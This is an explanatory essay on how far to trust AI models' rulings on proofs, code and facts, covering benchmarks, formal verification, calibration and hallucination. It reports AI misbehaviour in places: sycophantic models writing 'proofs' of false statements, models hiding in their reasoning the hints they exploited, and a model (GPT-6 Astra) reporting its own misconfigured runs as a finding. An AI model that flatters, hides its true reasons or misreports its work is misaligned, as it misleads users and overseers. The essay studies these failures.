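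The length of the proof also shows how much the checker contributes. In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, small error rates ruined long answers. If a model had a 99.9999 per cent chance of writing each line of a proof correctly, independently of the other lines, it would complete 17 million lines without a mistake about once in 24 million attempts. Lean reports errors as the model works, so the model can correct each one before they accumulate. Because this reliability comes from the model and the checker together, we can't assume that the same model is as reliable when it answers a question in a chat window.

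Long proofs are much harder to assess without a proof checker. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that a 940-page human-written draft proof by Alessandro Masullo appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in Masullo's draft.

### Asking for a proof of something false

People sometimes ask a chatbot to prove a statement they don't realize is false. For example, someone might ask it to prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. This is true for n = 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The chatbot should point this out, but a sycophantic one may write a convincing "proof" instead.

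In *BrokenMath* (2025), Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev rewrote problems from that year's competitions as 504 plausible but false statements and gave them to models. GPT-5 did best but still accepted the false statement 29 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70 per cent of the time. Telling the models to check the statement first made this less common but didn't eliminate it. A language model judged the answers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

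These figures are for models from 2025, and the newest models may do much better. MathArena, a project from the same research group, has since made a set of false statements from research papers, where familiarity with well-known competition problems helps less.

The results of 2026 suggest that strong models don't simply repeat what experts believe. Aaronson mentions that he and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007 whether a suitable source of classical information would make every quantum operation efficient to carry out. OpenAI's model proved that it would, though most experts had expected otherwise. But this may not apply when a user writes "prove that" and has already taken a side, because a researcher who poses an open problem may have no preferred answer.

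Lean largely removes this danger for anyone able to use it. A false statement has no valid proof, so if a model goes along with a user's false claim, its code will fail Lean's check unless the kernel has a bug. The user still has to read the statement in the code, since the model could change it to a true one without saying so.

### Do new proofs refute the "recombination" view?

The new proofs show that language models can produce text that isn't close to any passage in their training data, because no passage contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Models do build their proofs from known rules and earlier theorems, but so do human mathematicians. The common sceptical claim that models only recombine familiar text is more interesting if it means that they combine known techniques without ever adding one of their own.

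The Unique Games proof is also evidence against that claim. *What the Machine Invented* identifies a new component in the proof, a way of encoding information that random noise seldom disturbs. The model designed this encoding so that an existing theorem by Subhash Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra would apply to it unchanged. The proof therefore relies on difficult human work but applies it to something new. Moshkovitz, who knew the encodings that earlier researchers had tried, called this one "completely new" and bizarre.

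The model must make good guesses about what to try when it searches for a new proof. A sceptic can reply that it might try enormous numbers of combinations and keep whatever the checker accepts, but the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, and the average result took only a few hours of computing. The objection is stronger as a warning about reliability. We can't tell from a list of solved problems how often the model failed, so the statistics on attempted problems that OpenAI published with its results are important.

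People also contributed to some of these proofs. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. For *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), David Turturean chose the problem, which concerns quantum computing, and built the software around the model. Copies of the model then proposed ideas, tested them and supervised one another.

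Sceptics can accept all these proofs without giving up their arguments about grounding or consciousness. But the proofs make it much harder to say, as Bender did in 2024, that a language model's correct output is correct "just by chance".

Sceptics have a better point about explanation. We expect people who understand a proof to be able to explain it, and neither the 250,000 pages on the Riemann hypothesis nor the paper on unique games explains much. But when Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra what the new component was supposed to do, it gave her reasonable statements by combining claims from all over the paper.

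People can also improve a poor explanation by working on it. The Komlós conjecture is that, given any collection of vectors of length at most 1, we can add or subtract each one so that every coordinate of the total stays below a fixed constant. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) recounts that the first proof, by an AI research agent, was very technical. Afonso Bandeira found that much of the technical machinery was unnecessary unless one wanted the best possible constant, and Karingula and Lovett then found an elementary proof. Aaronson expects the same work on the Riemann hypothesis to take years.

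## Programming: predicting, running and verifying code

Lean proofs are programs, but most programs come without a proof that they work. When someone asks a chatbot what a given program does, its reply is a ruling, because the rules of the programming language determine the correct answer. Whether a new program works depends on what the person who asked for it wanted, which they often haven't fully written down.

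A model can get better at predicting a program's output without getting better at fixing bugs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes an experiment in which Meta trained a model on step-by-step records of Python programs running. Its score at predicting outputs rose from 44.6 to 73.9 per cent, while its score at fixing bugs in real software went from 18.6 to 18.4 per cent.

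### A short program with a surprising output

The author of this Python code wanted a new list of chess moves each time:

```
def add_move(move, game=[]):
    game.append(move)
    return game

first = add_move("e4")
second = add_move("d4")
print(first, second)
```

The program prints ['e4', 'd4'] ['e4', 'd4'], as anyone can confirm by running it. The "game=[]" in the first line supplies an empty list if the caller doesn't provide one, but Python creates that list only once, when it reads the definition, and every call without a list of its own shares it. So "first" and "second" are two names for the same list, which already holds both moves when the last line prints it. The natural guess, ['e4'] ['d4'], assumes that each call gets a new list. Someone who half remembers that the calls share a list may answer ['e4'] ['e4', 'd4'], overlooking that the second call also changes "first".

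Programming tutorials often warn about shared default lists, so a chatbot may well get this right without running anything, which makes the example a poor test. If we change the second line to "game = game + [move]", Python builds a new list on each call and the output becomes ['e4'] ['d4']. A model that had only learned to expect trouble from default lists would get this version wrong.

### Predicting outputs without running the code

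CRUXEval, the best-known test of this ability, has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. The model receives a function and an input and has to state the exact output. According to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the designers kept only functions that an undergraduate-level programmer could work out mentally. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99 per cent on the original questions, so the test can no longer separate the best models.

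*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* sets a harder test, with 371 Python and C++ programs that are mostly solutions to programming contests. The researchers gave each program one input that led to a short run and another that led to a longer one. One program, for instance, updates two counts as it goes through a string of zeros and ones. It prints 9 for the five-character string 00110 and 251502 for a string of 1,002 characters. The models also had to give the values of certain variables partway through the long run. They had no tools, and missing answers count as wrong in these scores:

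| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values partway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

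Models predict what code will do far better when they reason in writing, because they can write down the variables after each step. When asking a chatbot for a prediction, it therefore helps to turn reasoning on, or at least to ask for the steps.

Longer runs were harder even when the code was identical. In 2,397 comparisons on Python programs, switching to the longer input turned 528 correct answers into wrong ones and only 147 wrong answers into correct ones. Small errors that add up, as in the Tower of Hanoi, would produce this pattern. But the longer inputs also involved larger numbers and different parts of the code, so length may not be the only cause.

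GPT-5.6-Sol gave the correct final output more often than the correct intermediate values, even though a step-by-step calculation would have to compute those values first. The model may sometimes have found a formula for the final result and skipped the steps. The question about intermediate values was also harder because it usually asked for several at once, and one wrong value made the whole answer wrong.

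Real library code can be much harder still. The researchers asked 120 questions about one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The best model answered six correctly and the others none. One routine can't represent library code in general, but these results are a reason not to assume that a model that can follow short functions can also follow the software people use.

### Renamed variables and rearranged code

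Renaming the variables in a Python program doesn't change its output. In the chess program, for example, "move" and "game" could become "path" and "size" throughout. The output also stays the same if programmers swap the two branches of an "if" and reverse its condition, rewrite one kind of loop as another, or add lines that never run. A model that recognised the program could therefore still answer correctly from memory, whereas the move to base 9 changed the correct answer along with the rule.

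Spiess and colleagues applied such changes to CRUXEval. They gave the variables common names from unrelated projects, so the new names were familiar but unhelpful. In a separate experiment, they changed only the inputs.

| Model | Original | Restructured code | Renamed variables | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% | 96.6% |
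| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 79.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro's score barely depended on the names or the exact inputs, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised the answers. GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points or more under every change. It also fell to 76 per cent on the original code and inputs when the researchers reworded the instructions, so its 99 per cent may be the unusual result. Contamination could explain that result, since CRUXEval's answers are public. However, the researchers used each company's default settings, which may allow different amounts of reasoning. That might also explain why the small GPT-5 Nano did better than GPT-5.2.

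GPT-5.2's errors were concentrated in certain programs. For 56 per cent of the programs, it predicted the output correctly for every changed input. If its errors had been independent and occurred at the same overall rate, that figure would have been only about 10 per cent. A user can therefore test the model on several inputs whose outputs are already known and, if it gets those right, place more trust in its prediction for a new input to the same program.

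An average score can also stay the same while many individual answers change. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two small models on code that describes computer chips. Renaming the variables raised one model's score by almost ten points, but 19.5 per cent of its previously correct answers became wrong. Adding redundant parentheses, which don't affect the chip, made 22 per cent of one model's correct answers wrong and 27 per cent of the other's.

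The wording of the question also affects accuracy. In CRUXEval, models are asked what value a function returns and are not told that a program may stop with an error. When Spiess and colleagues used inputs that caused errors, GPT-5.2 named the right error only 15 per cent of the time. After they added an instruction and an example about errors, GPT-5.2 rose to 81 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 49 to 98 per cent. It is therefore better to ask a chatbot "What happens when I run this?" than "What does this return?", because the second question implies that the program returns something.

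### What passing the tests shows

To judge whether a new program works, programmers usually write tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Suppose someone asks for a function that recognises leap years and receives this:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The function checks whether the year divides by four. It gives the right answer for 2023, 2024 and 2028, so it passes tests that cover only those years. But it wrongly reports that 2100 is a leap year. Tests are a partial specification because they define what the program must do only for the tested inputs. A function that stored the answers for those three years and returned "False" for every other year would also pass.

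The best-known tests of models on whole software projects work in the same way. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a fault in an open-source project and changes the code, and a program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. SWE-Bench Pro uses longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

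OpenAI then audited the tasks and estimated that about 30 per cent were broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details that weren't in the instructions. Others checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. Five engineers reviewed each task that an automatic filter had flagged and found 249 broken ones, leaving 482 sound tasks. A score of 80.3 per cent means 587 passes, so at least 105 of them must have come from broken tasks. The model may have solved some of those properly, but passing a broken task isn't enough to show that. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the test.

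The rapid rise is still good evidence of progress, because faulty tasks were in the set from the start, but it is weaker evidence about any particular piece of code. Rewarding a model during training for passing tests also favours any code that passes, even if it handles little beyond the tested cases.

### What maintainers thought of code that had passed

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to accept. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three Python projects review 296 changes written by AI systems from 2024 and 2025. Of these changes, 265 had passed the SWE-bench tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

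The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers approved only 68 per cent of 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted.

Maintainers rejected some changes only because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which is a matter of judgement. They rejected others that passed the tests but broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported fault. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the pass rate rose sharply, but so did the number of changes that passed the tests despite faults in their core functionality. Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often, but most of that gain was in changes that maintainers still rejected, only for poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly in code quality.

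METR warns against treating its result as a limit on what models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share of rejections may be lower now. The opposite error, where tests reject a valid change, seems to be rare in SWE-bench Verified. In a small check covering 27 faults, maintainers found only one such case.

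### Packages that don't exist

Programmers install packages of shared code from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A chatbot sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can then register the invented name and publish malicious code under it, a trick known as slopsquatting.

In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found that 5.2 per cent of the packages mentioned by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7 per cent of those mentioned by open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment on five newer models with almost 200,000 answers and found rates from 3.6 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini.

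The rates for commercial models have barely fallen, because the best model of 2024 already had a rate of 3.6 per cent. The open model DeepSeek V3.2 invented 4.8 per cent of its names, far below the 2024 average for open models, but this compares one strong model with a mixed group. Neither Claude model used extended reasoning and GPT-5.4-mini used as little as possible, so the rates may be lower for models that reason at length or look names up.

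Marking these answers is difficult because a package's name can differ from the name used to import it. A program that uses the package PyYAML, for example, contains the line "import yaml", and earlier versions of Churilov's study counted some correct lines like this as inventions. Correcting this and checking the live registries lowered every model's rate of invention by about a fifth.

Looking up a name in the registry shows whether the package exists, but not whether it is the right one or safe to install. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names that small models invented already belonged to poor-quality packages or lookalikes. Churilov counts a name as invented only if no such package existed at the time, so his rates leave out mistakes of this kind. About 1 per cent of the invented names became real packages within six months. At least 23 names that the models suggested had previously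 hosted malware. Running the code is the best way to find out what a program prints, but it is a bad way to check a package because installing the package may be enough to cause harm.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Formal verification proves a claim about a program for all possible inputs instead of testing a sample of them. The largest project of this kind, by Anthropic and the company Theorem, began with fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of random or distorted inputs to find crashes. Google runs such tests on open-source libraries through a service called OSS-Fuzz. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library.

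According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project turned each of these tests into a formal statement that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the memory reserved for it, which attackers can often exploit. An assertion is a condition in the code that the programmer expects always to hold. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all.

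Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof checker comparable to Lean. They come to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Along the way Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the result as proofs of security properties in 123 libraries, but they have precise limits:

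| The proofs cover | They do not cover |
|---|---|
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Code that runs from 239 entry points | Other uses of the same libraries |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong results that cause none of these |
| Programs compiled for RISC-V processors | The same libraries compiled for other processors |
| A mathematical model of the processor and Linux | Any way in which the real ones differ from the model |

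A library that reads images could therefore pass while turning every picture upside down. Proving that a program gives the right results requires a statement of what those results are. Such a statement exists for zlib, a widely used compression method, and OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version follows the published standard.

Because the proofs are about compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. But the proofs apply only to the compiled RISC-V code, and most personal computers use x86 processors. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux program for x86. Human experts guided the models in that project.

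Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. This is true of the proof, but mistakes in the specification, the statement of what the program should do, still matter. Suppose the specification for the leap-year function requires only that every year it accepts be divisible by four. The faulty function meets this specification for all years, and so does a function that accepts no years.

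Such mistakes are common even in specifications that experts have approved. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a set of programming tasks with specifications in Lean, and found arguable errors in 80 of 161. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, add that a proof may be about a simplified model of the code instead of the code itself. They discuss an engineer who had Claude restate a piece of software in Lean, which led to 16 sets of corrections. The corrections were useful, but they didn't show that the software was correct.

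### What each check costs

| Check | What a good result shows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | The reader found no fault | Time and skill |
| Running it once | What it does with that input | Usually seconds, plus any harm the program does |
| Testing it | Correct results on the tested inputs | Working out the correct results in advance |
| Proving it | The specified property, for every input covered | A precise specification and a very long proof |

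A check that takes more resources doesn't always replace those that take fewer. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two tools that Google uses to find security faults in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. In six months, a language model that reads and reasons about code found 45 faults and a fuzzer found 37. A quarter of the reports overlapped, though further experiments put the overlap nearer 60 per cent. Either way, each tool found many faults that the other missed, and Groß recommends using both.

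Fuzzers are especially poor at finding logic bugs, where a program breaks an unstated rule about how it should behave but doesn't crash. The leap-year function has one that a reader who knows the calendar may notice at once, but a fuzzer could run the function on every year and report nothing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for such bugs, and the simplest worked best.

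Proving code correct used to take so much work that few projects attempted it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. In July 2025 Category Labs needed four person-weeks to prove by hand that every transaction its payment system accepted could cover its fees. The company's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* estimates that AI agents could now do more than 95 per cent of that proof. Someone would still have to decide what to prove.

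## Whether a model's confidence and reasons show that a ruling is right

Most people who ask a chatbot for a ruling have no answer key, test suite or proof checker. They can see how confident the reply sounds and what reasons it gives. They can also ask again, try another chatbot, or object and see whether the answer changes. Each of these signs is some evidence of whether the ruling is correct, though often weaker evidence than people assume.

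### Calibration

A chatbot is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the rulings it gives with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent should be correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 80 per cent of the days forecast to have an 80 per cent chance of rain.

A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. A chatbot that tosses a coin to decide whether castling is legal, and always reports 50 per cent confidence, is calibrated because it is right about half the time, but its rulings are worthless. To be useful, confidence also has to be higher for correct rulings than for incorrect ones.

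Researchers can measure a model's confidence by reading the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer, by asking it for a percentage, or by showing the model its own answer and reading the probability it gives to "true". In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) used the first method to test three models on question answering and found that their probabilities were not well calibrated.

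Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported better results in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Anthropic's larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format, and fairly good at estimating whether their own answers were true. The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. The predicted probabilities rose when the prompt included a relevant source, as they should, but were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

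Pretraining encourages calibration. If a model consistently gave its top answers too much probability, lowering those probabilities would reduce its loss, so training tends to correct this overconfidence. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this explanation. The model was well calibrated after pretraining, and reinforcement learning (the stage of post-training that rewards good answers) made it less so.

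This kind of calibration matches a model's probabilities to its training text. In the earlier castling example, where 60 per cent of writers gave the wrong answer, a perfect predictor would also give that answer a probability of 60 per cent. Its confidence is a good guide to whether an answer is right only on subjects where most of what people write is correct.

A chatbot's users rarely see these probabilities and have to go by its wording, which is a worse guide. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined a reward model, a program that scores answers during post-training in place of a human rater. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with phrases of certainty 0.82, and statements with phrases of doubt −1.86. Human raters also marked down expressions of doubt. A language model trained on such scores learns to leave out "I think" even when it has reason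 to be unsure. The experiment is almost three years old, but it is still a reason not to read a plain, firm answer as a sign of high confidence.

### Why models guess

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

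Their explanation starts with pretraining. Suppose we mix true statements with an equal number of random false ones and ask a classifier to sort them. Any language model can serve as this classifier, by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. A model that writes only true statements, and still matches the range of its training text, would have to sort well. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

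rate of false statements when writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors when sorting.

The factor of two arises because true and false statements each make up half of the sorting test. The exact result subtracts one term for poor calibration and another that is small when there are far more false statements than true ones. If a model can do no better than missort 10 per cent of statements about birthdays, it will therefore write false ones about 20 per cent of the time, even if its training text contained no errors.

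True birthdays are hard to tell from false ones because no pattern connects a name to a date. For facts like these, the proof gives a more specific estimate, based on Alan Turing's method for judging how much a sample has missed. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often in the text.

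Most rulings do have a rule connecting the question to the answer, so they are closer to another of the paper's examples, counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out letter by letter and reliably finds the single D. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's error to a poor model rather than a missing fact. One obstacle is that the model receives the word in tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters.

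Rulings can still depend on arbitrary facts, such as the penalty for a rare infringement, which a model can't work out by reasoning if the rulebook hardly appeared in its training text. Errors in the training text, such as the careless version of the castling rule, also cause wrong rulings.

Still, hallucination isn't inevitable. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program with a list of stored answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Developers could use post-training to move a model in that direction. According to the paper, they have only partly done so because the field's tests reward guessing. Of ten widely used benchmarks, nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". Developers want high scores, and a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits it doesn't know.

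### When a guess is worth making

Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state how confident a model needs to be before it answers. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's probability of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than 0. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and cancelling the pt on both sides leaves p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

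With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model that is 60 per cent confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should abstain. The same model should make a different choice under other penalties:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Best choice |
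|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guesses cost nothing) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Most benchmarks follow the top row and take no points off for wrong answers, so even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right has a positive expected score.

Users can apply the same rule to their own decisions. For a friendly game, a ruling that is probably right may be good enough. If acting on a wrong ruling would do nine times as much harm as acting on a correct one would do good, users need at least 90 per cent confidence to act without a further check.

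The rule relies on calibration, however. A model that reports 80 per cent confidence but is right only 60 per cent of the time will answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points on each such question. Stating the threshold in the prompt can't correct this overconfidence.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers. Its original version had 6,000 short factual questions on subjects such as law, medicine and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). One question is which type of error JavaScript produces when a program uses the "delete" operator on "super.prop". The models have no tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

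The test's hallucination rate is

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + unanswered).

This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, out of all the questions it doesn't get right. In autumn 2026, the rates ranged from 4 to 59 per cent. The October figures are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures are from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

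| Model and reasoning effort | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | November | 59% |

A model can have a hallucination rate of 50 per cent and still give mostly correct answers if it gets enough of the questions right, because the rate is not the share of its answers that are wrong. The test's overall score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 with a hallucination rate of 50 per cent, so it got about 65 per cent of the questions right and 17 per cent wrong, which means that about one in five of its answers was wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 per cent right and about 5 per cent wrong, or roughly one wrong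 answer in 14. Carbon got fewer questions right than Opus, but a user could rely more on the answers it gave.

A low hallucination rate doesn't always have this benefit. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26 per cent and GPT-5 had 81 per cent, but Haiku answered 16 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 39 per cent correctly. Of the questions each model answered, leaving aside partially correct answers, Haiku got 58 per cent wrong and GPT-5 got 56 per cent wrong. Haiku abstained much more often, but it was no better at choosing which questions to answer.

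Developers can reduce guessing considerably. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Newer models don't always guess less, since GPT-6.2 Astra's rate two months later was 59 per cent, although Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced some of the questions in between. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* has mostly OpenAI authors, and OpenAI's newest models have the highest rates in the table.

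The test measures recall of facts, so it doesn't give the error rate for rulings. It is more relevant to whether a chatbot will admit that it doesn't know a rule. If a model with a high rate has never seen the rulebook of an obscure game, it will probably invent a rule about as often as it admits that it doesn't know. Giving it the rulebook removes much of the need to guess.

### Whether written reasons reflect what decided the answer

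A chatbot may explain its ruling with bad reasons, or with good reasons that had nothing to do with how it reached the ruling. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what determined the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly, but its explanation was unfaithful because it described the method taught in school, which it hadn't used.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models' written reasoning reflects how they reached their answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

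Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning was longer when it left out the hint, averaging 2,064 tokens, compared with 1,439 when it mentioned the hint. Both models were also less likely to mention hints on harder questions, where users most need an honest explanation.

The same researchers also rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six training set-ups they mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. Rewarding a model for its answers therefore doesn't by itself teach it to give honest reasons.

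Iván Arcuschin, Jett Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. A model sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument for each. They took a systematic pattern of such answers as a sign that the model had favoured an answer and then found reasons for it. They found this pattern in 13 per cent of the pairs for GPT-4o mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on.

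The same Claude model thus looks unfaithful on one test and almost perfectly faithful on the other because the two percentages measure different things. The hint experiment counts only cases in which something improper had already influenced the answer, while the paired questions show how often a certain bias occurs at all. An ordinary question with no hint is closer to the second situation. But many real prompts do contain a hint, because people mention what they or their opponent think the answer is.

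All these models date from early 2025 or before. A 2026 example also gives reason for caution about explanations, though it concerns their correctness rather than their faithfulness. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their token allowance too low, and 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only Astra's report would have had little reason to suspect the set-up.

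A model's reasons can still be useful, because the reader can check them. Suppose a chatbot says that White may castle, and explains how the position meets each condition in the Laws of Chess. A player can verify each statement from the board and the record of the game. If they are all true, the ruling is correct, even if the model reached it by recalling a similar question. An explanation that only restates the rule gives the player much less to check.

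### Asking again and asking another model

Asking the same question several times is an easy test. Anyone could see that the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave couldn't all be right, even without knowing the true date. The test works best with a new conversation each time, since a model that can see its earlier answer may continue from it.

Repetition can also improve the answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues had a model solve each school arithmetic problem many times and took the most common result. This raised the accuracy of PaLM, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. Wrong solutions tended to end in many different numbers, while correct ones ended in the same number. Answers that more of the solutions agreed on were also more likely to be right.

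Taking the majority of several attempts helps less with a yes-or-no ruling, because all the errors give the same wrong answer. Repetition makes the majority more likely to match the answer the model tends to give, whether that answer is right or wrong. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time on a particular question, and its attempts are independent, the majority of five attempts is right 94 per cent of the time. In the castling example, where the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 32 per cent of the time with five attempts and about 15 per cent with 25.

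Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" shows the same problem. DeepSeek-V3 gave wrong answers in all ten attempts, so no vote among them could have produced the right one. Kalai and colleagues report that Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, so asking either of them wouldn't have helped much.

Rephrasing the question tests whether the answer depends on the wording. A player can ask whether castling is legal in a position, then ask in a separate conversation whether it is illegal. If the chatbot says "yes" to both, at least one answer is wrong. Consistent answers are weaker evidence, because a model that has learned the careless rule will apply it however the player phrases the question.

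What a second model adds depends on how far it shares the first one's mistakes. Suppose two chatbots each rule correctly on 80 of 100 positions:

| Errors that both make | Rulings on which they agree | Share of agreed rulings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (as expected if errors are independent) | 68 | 94% |
| 10 | 80 | 88% |
| 20 (all of them) | 100 | 80% |

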